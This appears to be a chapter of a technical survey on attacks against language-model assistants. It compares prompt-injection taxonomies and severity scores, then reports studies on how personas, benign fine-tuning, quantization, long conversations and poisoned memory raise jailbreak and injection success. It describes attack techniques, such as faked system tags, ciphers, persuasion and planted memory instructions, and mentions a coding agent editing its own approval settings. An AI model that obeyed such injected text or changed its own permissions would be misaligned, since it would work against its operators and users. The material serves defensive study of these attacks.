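Like the repair test, two classifications published in 2026 tie their classes to defences and require a choice about how finely to divide attacks. One has six classes and the other has a grid of 24 cells.

### Six parts of an injected text

PIAtlas, Damianakis and Psounis's classification of prompt injections, holds the attacker's request fixed and groups attacks by what else in the text the attacker could change to make the model comply. It divides a model's handling of an instruction in its context into six decisions. The model reads the text, attributes it to a source, recognises an instruction and ranks it against the ones it already has, weighs the reasons for complying, judges the request in light of the situation, and chooses the form of its response. Each decision depends on a different part of the text, and PIAtlas has one class for each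 part.

Suppose a customer wants another buyer's address, which Brightwell's system prompt forbids the assistant to reveal.

| Class | What the attacker changes | How the customer might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Tell the assistant that its privacy rule has lapsed |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Format the message to look like part of the system prompt |
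| Obfuscation | How legible the text is to a checker | Write the request in a cipher |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claim to be the buyer's brother in an emergency |
| Scenario framing | The world or role in which the model acts | Set the request in a story where addresses are public |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Demand an answer that consists only of a street and a number |

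The classes apply to stretches of text, so a message can belong to several. About 62% of 4,663 attack templates (attack texts with the specific request removed) from 13 benchmarks belonged to more than one class. Almost all of them included instruction manipulation, because even a plain command counts as such.

Most of the boundary rules depend on which part changed. A customer who falsely writes that he is a manager is using social engineering, but if he puts the same claim inside a fake system tag, it is structural spoofing. Arguing the model out of a refusal is social engineering, while forbidding it to refuse is output coercion. White text on a white page belongs to no class because the model reads it normally and only people miss it. Invisible characters that reach the model count as obfuscation.

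PIAtlas does not classify attacks by delivery, goal or search method, and it excludes pure jailbreaks (those that override nobody's instructions). This keeps the classes distinct but omits much of what made real attacks dangerous. Damianakis and Psounis classified 13 publicly disclosed incidents, assigning each to at most three classes. EchoLeak combined instruction manipulation with social engineering. Exploiting the GitHub Copilot flaw took only a plain command, and the scheme has no class for Copilot's ability to edit its own approval settings. Damianakis and Psounis acknowledge that in many incidents the important trick was in how the attack was delivered.

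### Four targets and six defences

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* covers more kinds of attack, including jailbreaks and attempts to exhaust a system's resources. Its team used a language model to extract 2,521 distinct attacks from the research literature and sorted them into a taxonomy of 507 types. The team found no examples of 106 of those types in the papers, and added them from security writing and its own reasoning about threats. It then placed each type in a grid of targets and techniques.

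The four targets come from STRIDE, a checklist of six kinds of threat that software engineers have long used:

- **Safety bypass:** the model produces output that its safety training forbids.
- **Tool hijacking:** the model takes an action the attacker wants.
- **Data theft:** the attacker obtains private information.
- **Service disruption:** the system becomes slow, expensive or useless.

The grid drops STRIDE's other two threats, spoofing and repudiation, because the team considers them inapplicable to attacks on a running model. Spoofing does seem to apply, but it would fit better among the techniques than the threats, since the customer who signs as a manager pretends to be someone else to get a refund.

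A technique's column depends on the defence it gets past. The numbers show how many of the 507 types fall in each cell.

| Technique | Defence that would stop it | Safety bypass | Tool hijacking | Data theft | Service disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional | A model that always ranks instructions correctly | 78 | 9 | 10 | 13 |
| Persuasion and deception | Alignment training that withstands social manipulation | 108 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
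| Obfuscation | A model that decodes every disguise | 125 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Cross-modal (images, audio, video) | Safety measures that work equally well in every medium | 53 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Indirect injection | A model that always knows which text comes from outside | 0 | 45 | 0 | 4 |
| Model internals | Protection built into the model's architecture | 13 | 0 | 13 | 7 |

The first two targets differ in whether the model only produces output or also executes something. If a model writes the source code of a virus, the attack is a safety bypass. If it runs the code, calls a tool or changes a file, the attack is tool hijacking. The two need different defences, because a filter on the model's answers can catch the written virus, but only access controls or a sandbox can contain one that runs. The four-route grouping puts both kinds of code attack in one route, getting malicious code "written or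 run".

The grid has room for some attacks that the four routes miss. The customer who asks for an endless comparison of manuals fits under service disruption by an instructional technique. EchoLeak also clearly fits under data theft by indirect injection, yet the grid lists no types in that cell. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* describes the cell as a gap in the research papers. But EchoLeak happened in 2025, and two of the benchmarks the paper examines test this kind of attack, so the cell is probably empty because of how the team sorted its types.

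### Where the four routes go

The standards bodies use other criteria. According to Damianakis and Psounis, the 2025 NIST taxonomy sorts attacks by the attacker's objective and capabilities. OWASP has ranked prompt injection first in every edition of its list of risks for language-model applications since 2023. Its August 2026 entry on prompt injection sorts attacks by how the text arrives, how it spreads and how the attacker encodes it. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains a catalogue of attacks on AI called ATLAS. The August 2026 version sorts attacks first by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given stage, and then by technique. All three schemes distinguish direct from indirect injection, but they have little else in common.

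| Scheme | Exploiting a bias | Introducing false information | Malicious code | Circumventing a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIAtlas | Partly in social engineering | Partly in social engineering | No class, since running code is a goal | Spread over all six classes, without pure jailbreaks |
| *Talk is (Not) Cheap* | Partly in persuasion and deception | Partly in persuasion and deception | Tool hijacking if the code runs, safety bypass if the model only writes it | Mostly safety bypass, by any technique |
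| NIST | Spread over objectives | Spread over objectives, with data poisoning separate | Spread over objectives | Jailbreaks come under direct prompting |
| OWASP's entry on prompt injection | Spread over forms of delivery | Spread over forms of delivery | Spread over forms of delivery | Jailbreaks count as injections |
| MITRE ATLAS | Spread over stages | Spread over stages | Spread over stages | Spread over stages |

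Neither of the two 2026 research schemes gives bias or misinformation a row or class of its own, partly because both treat them as forms of persuasion. Damianakis and Psounis placed the categories of many earlier schemes in PIAtlas, including forty persuasion techniques that Zeng and colleagues drew from social science. PIAtlas puts anchoring, confirmation bias and false information under social engineering. The customer's fake signature and invented recall would go there too if he wanted a refund above the €100 limit. PIAtlas suggests defending against this class by training the model to resist persuasion and by verifying claims of authority outside the prompt. The four-route grouping uses almost the same two repairs to tell a bias from a falsehood.

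Another reason is that some of these attacks don't try to persuade the model to do anything. The forum post about a ten-year warranty contains no instruction, so PIAtlas has no place for it. It doesn't fit the grid either, because none of the six defences that define the columns is a fact check. A model that always knew which text came from outside would correctly treat the post as information, but could still believe it. The six defences also wouldn't stop a model from preferring the longer of two answers.

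Both schemes also leave out attacks during training, including the Gibble advertisements and the medical falsehoods planted in The Pile, which are among the best-measured examples of planted bias and misinformation. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* found 414 kinds of training attack in its papers and excluded them because they involve a different kind of attacker. That is reasonable for an audit of how deployed models respond to hostile input, but a laboratory that used either scheme as a complete checklist would not check its training data for attacks.

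### Forty-four earlier schemes

Damianakis and Psounis compared PIAtlas with 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and sets of labels, which contain 1,488 categories. Of these, 779 (52%) describe, at least in part, how the attacker constructs the text. The other 709 cover other things, such as the goal, the delivery, the stage of the attack or the attacker's access to the model. They include the two failures of safety training that Wei and colleagues proposed and the domain-based jailbreak taxonomy later extended, because these explain why an attack works. Most schemes are organised around something other than construction or mix several criteria, as the four-route grouping does.

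None of the 1,488 categories needed a seventh class, which Damianakis and Psounis count as evidence that six are enough. This is a fairly weak test, because they placed the categories in classes they had designed themselves, and anything that fitted no class could go among the 709. For example, an attacker might start with harmless questions and make each one slightly worse than the last. PIAtlas files each message separately, counts the gradual pressure as a form of social engineering, and treats the order of the messages as delivery. One could instead argue that the attack works because of the order, and that it needs its own defence, a check on the whole conversation.

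PIAtlas states what would change its number of classes. A new class must work through a part of the text that no existing class covers, not be expressible as a technique within an existing class, appear in at least three independent sources, and have a distinct defence. Two classes would merge if models turned out to make the two corresponding decisions as one. Few of the other schemes discussed here give critics such definite criteria to test.

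The earlier schemes also differ greatly in how finely they divide attacks. One that grew out of a prompt-hacking competition lists 29 techniques, while another, which builds injections from a formula, lists five. Only eight of the 29 schemes that Damianakis and Psounis compared most closely have a named category for structural spoofing. MITRE ATLAS is one of the eight, but NIST's and OWASP's schemes are not.

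Even the names of individual attacks vary, so counting names would overstate the number of distinct attacks. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* found 29 names for Greedy Coordinate Gradient across 376 papers.

### Do different people sort attacks the same way?

A classification is of little use for statistics if the result depends on who sorts the attacks. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to assign most attacks to types. Experts then reviewed a sample of 200 assignments and accepted 184 (92.0%).

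That figure depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. Two experts separately reviewed the same 115 items, and one accepted 92% of the model's choices while the other accepted 72%. In most of their disagreements, one accepted the model's choice and the other wanted a more specific type from the same branch of the taxonomy.

For the agreement between the two experts, the paper gives Cohen's kappa:

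κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items they agreed on, and pₑ is the share they would have agreed on by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

| What the experts had to agree on | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One of 507 types | 70.4% | 0.70 |
| One of 24 cells | 86.1% | 0.84 |

With 507 types, two people would almost never agree by chance, so kappa is nearly the same as plain agreement. The figure for cells matters more, since the paper's main claims concern cells. Both figures may be too high, because the experts reviewed the model's suggestion instead of sorting the attacks from scratch. Two people who see the same suggestion are more likely to give the same answer.

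The experts disagreed most about the less-studied targets. They chose different cells for six of 15 attacks that disclose information and for four of 15 that disrupt a service. When a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, re-sorted the 200 attacks, it chose the same target 94.5% of the time but the same cell only 80.5% of the time. People and models can apparently identify an attack's target more reliably than the defence it got past. The four-route grouping relies on identifying the defence, so people and models may apply it inconsistently.

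PIAtlas needs a different measure because one text can have several classes. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled 8,663 templates, and Damianakis labelled 300 of them without seeing the model's answers. Damianakis and Psounis then calculated the F1 score, which combines precision (how many of the model's labels were right) with recall (how many of the right labels it found). It equals

2 × (labels in common) / (model's labels + person's labels)

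The "micro" version pools all six classes before this calculation. The model gave the 300 templates 800 class labels, and Damianakis gave them 776. The published agreement rates imply that they had 767 labels in common, which gives 2 × 767 / (800 + 776) = 0.97.

Leaving out instruction manipulation, which the model could hardly get wrong because nearly every template has it, lowers this score only to 0.96. The model and Damianakis agreed much less on the 34 techniques into which PIAtlas divides its classes, choosing exactly the same set for only 56% of the templates.

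The more serious limit is that the only human labeller had helped to write the rules. The score of 0.97 therefore shows only that a model can apply the rules as one of their writers does. Nobody has yet tested whether two people who had no part in writing them would interpret them the same way. The grid's kappa of 0.84, despite its faults, comes closer to measuring that.

Damianakis and Psounis also looked for their classes without using labels. They had a program convert each template into a list of numbers, with an instruction to represent its rhetorical strategy and ignore its topic, and then group similar templates. The groups' agreement with the PIAtlas labels scored 0.51, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Grouping the templates by source benchmark scored 0.40.

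The text of the templates differs somewhat by class, but much of what the program detected was each benchmark's style. On a map with ten groups, two templates with identical techniques but from different benchmarks landed in the same group only 0.3% of the time, compared with 15% for a random pair.

### What the benchmarks miss

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* used its grid to check what three of the main public benchmarks cover. HarmBench tests jailbreaks, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo test attacks that plant text for an agent to read.

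| Benchmark | Cells it tests |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | Safety bypass by four techniques: instructional, persuasion, obfuscation and cross-modal |
| InjecAgent | Tool hijacking and data theft, both by indirect injection |
| AgentDojo | The same two cells as InjecAgent |

Together the three benchmarks cover at most six of the 24 cells. HarmBench tests two of its four cells with only two or three methods each, so a stricter count that leaves those two out gives a total of four. HarmBench shares no cells with the other two benchmarks, but those two overlap with each other, although the paper describes all three as having no cells in common. The team examined three more benchmarks, which added no new cells.

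The six benchmarks cover six of the 24 cells (25%), but those cells contain 409 of the 507 attack types (about 81%). Neither percentage measures risk. The first gives a cell with one obscure attack as much weight as a cell with 125, and the second rises when benchmarks test whatever researchers already write about most. It is more useful to look at what the benchmarks miss. The clearest gap is service disruption, which none of them tests.

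This gap would be hard to close by adding prompts to an existing benchmark. The paper cites the OverThink attack, which made reasoning models use up to 46 times as many tokens while still giving correct answers. A judge that checks the answers for harmful content would not detect this. Another attack, ThinkTrap, reduced a service to 1% of its capacity with five requests a minute. A benchmark for such attacks has to record tokens, waiting time and cost, and the six benchmarks record none of these.

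PIAtlas shows a different gap, in how benchmark attacks are worded. Damianakis and Psounis compared the 4,663 benchmark templates with 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant. The assistant had working defences, including classifiers to detect injections, and competitors could retry after each failure.

| Class | Benchmark templates | Competition templates |
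|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario framing | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | 8% | 12% |

Attackers who faced live defences disguised their text far more often than benchmark writers did. Correcting for the model's labelling errors changes the obfuscation rates only slightly, to 63.2% for the attackers and 4.6% for the benchmarks.

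The size of the gap partly depends on one benchmark. Agent Security Bench supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 benchmark templates and has practically no obfuscation, because it combines 400 tool names with five standard wordings. Without it, the benchmark rate would be roughly 9%, still far below the competition's 69%. PIAtlas also counts rewording and translation as obfuscation, not only ciphers, so the 69% doesn't mean that most competitors used ciphers.

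The comparison counts how often attackers tried each class of attack, which may differ from how often each class worked. Only 1.4% of the distinct submissions to the competition achieved their objective. Without success rates for each class, it is unclear whether competitors used disguise because it helped or because they guessed that it would. The results also come from a single competition with an email assistant, and attackers might behave differently against a coding agent.

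None of the AgentDojo templates uses scenario framing or output coercion, and only 8% use obfuscation. This is a good reason to distrust high scores for some defences. A detector that blocks every attack in AgentDojo has been tested on hardly any disguised text. The problem is smaller for isolation and permissions, which don't depend on how the attacker words the request.

### Severity scores

None of these schemes indicates which attack to fix first. Security teams usually decide that with a severity score, such as the one that Microsoft gave EchoLeak. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether such scores work for attacks on language models. They took 56 published attacks, eight each of seven types, and rated them with four systems:

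- **CVSS** gives a software flaw up to 10 points, based on how easy it is to exploit and how much damage it does.
- **DREAD** averages five ratings, such as the damage done and the number of users affected.
- **OWASP Risk Rating** multiplies likelihood by impact.
- **SSVC** uses a decision tree to say how urgently someone should fix the flaw.

They concluded that the scores varied little from one attack to another. SSVC was the least helpful for setting priorities. It rated 22 of the 24 prompt injection, evasion and model extraction attacks "immediate", its highest level of urgency. (Evasion attacks alter a text slightly so that a model misclassifies it, and extraction attacks recover training data or private details through queries.)

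CVSS has trouble for a different reason, which its formula makes clear. For a flaw whose effects stay within one system, the basic score is the sum of two numbers, rounded up:

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

C, I and A are the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other four factors are where the attacker must be (AV), how complex the attack is (AC), what privileges it needs (PR) and whether a user has to act (UI). The scorer picks each value from a short list.

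All eight evasion attacks received the same values for everything except complexity. Their impact was 3.6, and their exploitability was 3.9 if the attack was simple and 2.2 if it was complex. The eight attacks therefore received only two scores, 7.5 and 5.9, although they were quite different. The factor for the attacker's position had the same value for all 40 attacks in five of the seven types, so it did not help distinguish among them. In CVSS, this factor is meant to separate flaws that anyone on the internet can reach from flaws that require touching the machine. It has no setting for an attacker who needs a copy of the model's weights, which is a much more important distinction for language models.

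CVSS scores for prompt injections ranged from 5.9 to 9.3, and OWASP scores ranged from 1.9 to 4.4. Both systems therefore distinguished some attacks from others, so the general conclusion is too strong.

The scoring method may also have reduced the differences. Three language models, including GPT-4o, rated the attacks, and Mansour Bahar and Wazan averaged the ratings and questioned the models about apparent mistakes. Averaging pulls unusual ratings towards the middle. The models may also tend to give most attacks a 6, 7 or 8 on a ten-point scale, whatever the scoring system. A fair test would need security experts to rate the same attacks independently, though experts disagree too. The two official scores for EchoLeak, 9.3 and 7.5, differ by more than the scores for the simplest and most complex evasion attacks.

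These scores rate attacks in general, but the damage depends on the system under attack. CVSS has optional factors that let a company adjust a score to its own circumstances. Brightwell would need them because its assistant can issue refunds.

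## How the model's state changes which attack succeeds

Published success rates have the same limitation as severity scores. Researchers usually measure these rates on a model in its default condition, but Brightwell's assistant always runs with its system prompt.

**Model state** is the condition of the model when the attack arrives. It has five parts:

| Part of the state | At Brightwell | Who can change it |
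|---|---|---|
| Context | System prompt, conversation so far, retrieved manuals and forum posts | Brightwell, the customer, anyone with a forum account |
| Memory | Notes that the assistant keeps between sessions | The assistant, often on the basis of text that others wrote |
| Decoding settings | How readily the software picks a less likely next token | Brightwell |
| Weights | Any further training or compression since the model's release | The laboratory, or Brightwell if its contract allows |
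| Tool permissions | Looking up orders, issuing refunds up to €100 | Brightwell |

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, write the attack success rate as

ASR(m, a, s)

where m is the model, a is the attack and s is the state. Most published rates leave out s, which amounts to fixing it at a default. Park and colleagues use "state" only for the context and treat the other parts separately, but a customer's message meets all five parts at once, so the wider definition is more useful here. The model m is then the one its developer released, and any later change to its weights belongs to s.

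A fair comparison of two model states has to keep everything else the same, including the judge and, as Hong and colleagues point out, the defences and the sample of requests.

### The same attack under six states

Park and colleagues tested seven open models from 2023 and 2024 against the rewriting program PAIR and two other attack programs, AutoDAN and LAA. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to produce variants of handwritten jailbreaks. LAA searches for text to add to the request, using the probabilities that the target model assigns to possible next tokens.

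Each program prepared attacks for 50 harmful requests against the model in its default state. Park and colleagues then sent the same text to the model under five other system prompts, each describing a person with one of the "Big Five" personality traits. A reply counted as a success only if GPT-4 gave it 10 out of 10 for harmfulness. Without an attack, the requests succeeded 0% of the time in every state, so the personas did not jailbreak the models by themselves.

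Llama-2-7B showed the largest change:

| State | PAIR | LAA | AutoDAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 4% | 2% | 16% |
| Open | 2% | 14% | 16% |
| Conscientious | 2% | 58% | 16% |
| Extraverted | 8% | 16% | 18% |
| Agreeable | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| Neurotic | 0% | 44% | 18% |

AutoDAN worked best against the model in its default state, but LAA worked best when the model had a conscientious or neurotic persona. In the other six models, LAA came first or tied for first in every state. The personas therefore changed how often these attacks worked much more than they changed which one worked best.

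The rise from 2% to 58% is a rise from 1 success to 29. With only 50 requests, each rate needs a confidence interval, a range of underlying rates that fit the count reasonably well. A common 95% interval for a rate p measured on n requests is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Park and colleagues also repeated the test on the full set of 520 requests from which the 50 came.

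| State and number of requests | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, 50 | 1 | 2% | 0.4% to 10.5% |
| Conscientious, 50 | 29 | 58% | 44.2% to 70.6% |
| Default, 520 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.8% to 3.0% |
| Conscientious, 520 | 280 | 53.8% | 49.5% to 58.1% |

The intervals are too far apart for chance to plausibly explain the difference, but they only cover requests of the same kind. On two other sets of harmful requests, LAA never succeeded against Llama-2-7B in any state.

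The gap also depends on temperature, the decoding setting that controls how often the software picks a less likely token. Park and colleagues set it to 0, so the model always wrote the most likely token. At a temperature of 1, the setting used in the original LAA work, the default rate was 20% instead of 2%, and the gap between the states was smaller. With AutoDAN, the gap grew as the temperature rose. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) also found no general rule, since a higher temperature made Llama-based models more harmful but had no clear effect on Mistral-based ones.

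In 18 of the 21 pairs of model and attack, at least one of the five personas gave a higher attack success rate than the default. This is weak evidence that personas matter, because if the six rates differed only by luck, a persona would still have the highest rate in about 17 or 18 of the pairs. Half of the 18 increases also came from only one or two extra successes. The large changes are much better evidence, and some of them lower the success rate. For example, AutoDAN's success rate against Llama-3.1-8B fell from 54% to 2% under the agreeable persona.

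### Why no persona is safe in itself

The conscientious prompt produced the rise to 58%, even though it describes a cautious person who considers the consequences of their actions. It didn't cause a similar rise for the other two attacks on the same model. The agreeable persona lowered the success of all three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, but it raised LAA's rate against Llama-2-7B from 2% to 10%. The effect depends on the combination of model, attack and persona, so Brightwell can't make its assistant safer by choosing a trait that lowered attack success in someone else's test.

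For a given model and attack, a trait's effect is fairly consistent. Park and colleagues had another model reword each persona prompt ten times and ran LAA against Llama-2-13B with every version. The traits kept the same order, from open (46.8% average attack success) to agreeable (18.4%), but the exact wording still mattered. The original agreeable prompt gave 6%, below the default rate of 14%, while its rewordings averaged above the default. Testing only the original would have suggested that agreeableness protects this model.

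Ordinary job descriptions had similar effects. Park and colleagues took 15 role prompts that people had shared online, such as "English tutor", and used them as system prompts. All 15 raised LAA's success rate against Llama-2-7B, from the default 2% to between 10% and 86%. With Llama-2-13B, the rates ranged from 4% to 64%. A data analyst prompt gave 74% in the smaller model and 12% in the larger. For Llama-2-7B under this attack, the default rate looks like the exception, and a company that relied on it would badly underestimate its risk.

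Park and colleagues could predict which attacks would succeed by measuring the model's activations, just before it replied, along an axis related to the refusal direction. They didn't test whether moving the activations along that axis changes which attacks succeed. They also used old models, so current models may be more or less sensitive to personas.

### Harmless training can weaken refusals

Companies often fine-tune models on their own material, such as old help-desk conversations. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open chat models on harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points, although none of the requests used a jailbreak.

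The type of data made a large difference. The table covers seven of the models, lightly fine-tuned on 1,600 examples, with three runs for each model and dataset.

| Training data | Runs that weakened refusal by 10 points or more |
|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 21 of 21 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 18 of 21 |
| Code-Alpaca (programming instructions) | 15 of 21 |
| Maths problems and medical exam questions | 3 of 42 |

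Training all the weights weakened the model's refusals more. The original Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests, while fully fine-tuned versions complied with 54% to 84%. Runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended up as much as 26 points apart, so Brightwell would have to test the exact copy it deploys.

The fine-tuned models could still recognise harm. Cao and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each original model's activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, it worked about as well as before in all 138 versions. At the last token before the reply, harmful requests had moved towards the harmless ones, and further in versions that complied more. The likely repair is therefore to restore the link between recognising harm and refusing, though the classifier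 only shows what information the activations contain, and the model may not use it.

*RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the same maths problems that Cao and colleagues used substantially weakened the safety of two models. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, kept refusing after maths training in Cao and colleagues' tests. The difference is presumably due to the training settings or the safety tests.

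### Compression can push refusals either way

Quantization makes a model smaller by storing each weight with fewer bits, so that it can run on a laptop or a cheaper server. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 45 compressed versions of six small models. In ten of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points while the quality of ordinary answers fell little or not at all, so a company that checked only quality could have approved all ten.

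Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found smaller changes, in both directions, in three models stored at 4 bits per weight:

| Model | Test | Harmful or compliant replies, original | Same, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Harmful reply already begun for the model | 18.0% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Jailbreak prompts | 45.0% | 34.8% |
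| Qwen3-4B | Either | No significant change | No significant change |

The compressed Llama also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not simply become safer. None of the 8-bit versions changed significantly.

To find out why the direction varied, Kaya added errors of the same size as the rounding errors but in random patterns, which had almost no effect on average. Reversing the real errors appeared to reverse the effect, and doubling them made it larger. The direction therefore seems to depend on the particular rounding errors in a build, not just on the amount of compression. This helps explain why Kadadekar found over 20 points fewer refusals in two compressed versions of Llama 3.2 3B, while Kaya's version complied less. However, one study tested plain requests and the other tested jailbreaks.

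Software can also compress the context by replacing a long input with a shorter representation. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) found that this can weaken refusals even though the weights stay the same.

### When the attacker writes the history

When a customer sends a twentieth message, the model's state already includes the first nineteen. In a long conversation, the attacker therefore supplies both the attack (a) and much of the state (s).

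In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had one copy of a model play a user who kept pursuing a harmful request while another copy answered. They used two requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A safety classifier judged every reply.

| Model and request | Safe first replies | Safe sixth replies | Safe 51st replies |
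|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The classifier rated more of the user's later messages safe, while the replies kept getting worse. This is evidence against the explanation that the user became more persuasive. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the conversation history itself weakens the model, but they acknowledge that an innocent-looking follow-up can still pursue the original aim. Sending the same late message in a fresh conversation would be a cleaner test.

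Two follow-up messages can be enough to draw unsafe answers from commercial models. In *TAF-MED* (2026), simulated users said they intended to treat themselves, and unsafe medical guidance appeared in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies. A safe first reply did not reliably predict a safe conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe guidance in 25.8% of first replies, compared with 33.8% for GPT-5.4 Mini, but 96.2% of its conversations that began safely later turned unsafe, compared with 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

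Context length alone has less predictable effects. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded agents' contexts with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text. Refusals of harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40% in GPT-4.1-nano, stayed high in GPT-5 and at least halved in Grok 4 Fast. But Grok's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at the same length, so refusing less did not mean that it could carry out more harmful tasks.

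### What else is in memory

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna by planting an instruction in one tool result during an agent's first session, then following the agent through later sessions. Each session began with a fresh context plus whatever the memory system retrieved.

| Memory system | Later tasks affected, basic instruction | Later tasks affected, tuned instruction |
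|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% |

Graphiti stored nearly every planted instruction but retrieved it in only about a third of later tasks. It keeps the original text but returns short facts extracted from it. Those facts can omit the instruction, a protection that is probably accidental.

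In all five systems, the instruction affected fewer later tasks when about 50 harmless conversations were already in memory. In that test, which mixed several kinds of task, it affected at most 5.3% of later tasks, and none with Letta. A low rate per task can still leave many runs affected. With Memora, the 5.3% rate meant that the instruction affected at least one later task in 45% of runs.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger effect in an agent that looks up hospital records. The attacker told the agent that one patient's data had moved to another patient's number. With an empty memory, this worked 62% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 53% against Llama-3.1-8B. When the memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the same patient, the rates fell to 6.7% and 0%. The experiment used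 one pair of patients and one final question, so the size of the drop may not generalise.

Later success also depends on the subject of the user's next request. In agent tests reported in *Hidden in Memory* (2026), the system retrieved a planted memory for 94% to 98% of requests close to the attacker's aim, but for only 13% to 18% of distant ones. In the same paper, ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each stored the planted text in 24 of 25 attempts. Brightwell could make its assistant store and retrieve less, but *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that the settings that let an agent store and retrieve more, and so expose it to poisoning, also help it with long tasks.

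### Which part of the state each route needs

These experiments measured single routes. None tested all four against one model in several states, so the comparison between routes is inferred from how each one works.

| Route | Part of the state that probably matters most | Measured | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a bias | The other options in the context | Authority claims lost their advantage once every brand made them | A cue that wins one contest may be useless in the next |
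| Introducing false information | Other text on the subject, in the context or in memory | Honest memories cut the success of a false notice about a patient | Accurate pages in the context protect in a similar way |
| Getting malicious code written or run | Tool permissions | Default approval settings of coding agents | Removing the permission stops the code whatever the model does |
| Circumventing a policy | System prompt, conversation and weights | Changes in refusals with personas, fine-tuning and long conversations | How these changes combine in one deployed system |

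**Bias** also depends on the weights. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites tests of 50 compressed models in which up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased. Answers that the model was unsure of were 3 to 11 times more likely to switch. The tests covered social prejudice, but close choices between products may be just as unstable, because small cues matter most there.

A model's capability does little to protect it from **false information** in its memory. In *MemPoison* (2026), ten agents completed 91% to 97% of tasks correctly with clean memories, but poisoned memories changed 55% to 67% of their answers to the attacker's target. So Brightwell's forum post about a ten-year warranty should do the most damage when the assistant retrieves it without the official terms.

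**Policy circumvention** has the most direct evidence. A customer who wants another buyer's address can manipulate the conversation, and Brightwell's choice of system prompt or training data may already have weakened the model. Permissions matter less when the forbidden output is text, because the attack succeeds as soon as the assistant writes the address.

In **code injection**, an injected command has to pass two steps:

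P(command runs) = P(model writes it) × P(system runs it, given that the model writes it)

Context, memory and weights mostly affect the first factor, and permissions set the second. If better training cuts the first factor from 60% to 6% but the system runs everything, an attacker with 20 independent tries still has a 71% chance of succeeding at least once. If the assistant has no permission to run commands, the chance is zero however often the attacker tries. Removing that permission doesn't prevent harm from hostile code that a person copies out of the chat and runs elsewhere.

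Between these extremes, many systems ask a person for approval, and the second factor becomes the chance that the person says yes. *Takedown* (2025) compared the default settings of eight coding agents. Six asked the user before running terminal commands, one let the model decide whether to ask, and one ran them without asking. The same planted text could therefore lead to a command that needs a person's approval in one product and runs without it in another. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) tested coding agents under two permission settings and found that most attacks planted in a file failed. However, a model's resistance can change with every other part of its state.

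Permissions give this protection only if the attack can't change them. The attack on GitHub Copilot changed them, so Brightwell should keep permissions in software that the assistant can't edit.

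## How alignment changes which attack succeeds

Personas, fine-tuning and planted memories all act on a model that has already been through alignment training. People often claim that this training blocks some attacks and makes others possible. Researchers could test this by comparing three versions of a model: a base model, one trained to follow instructions, and one also trained to refuse harmful requests and rank instructions by their source. Developers rarely release the middle version separately, so most experiments compare a base model with a finished one.

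### Three versions of one help desk

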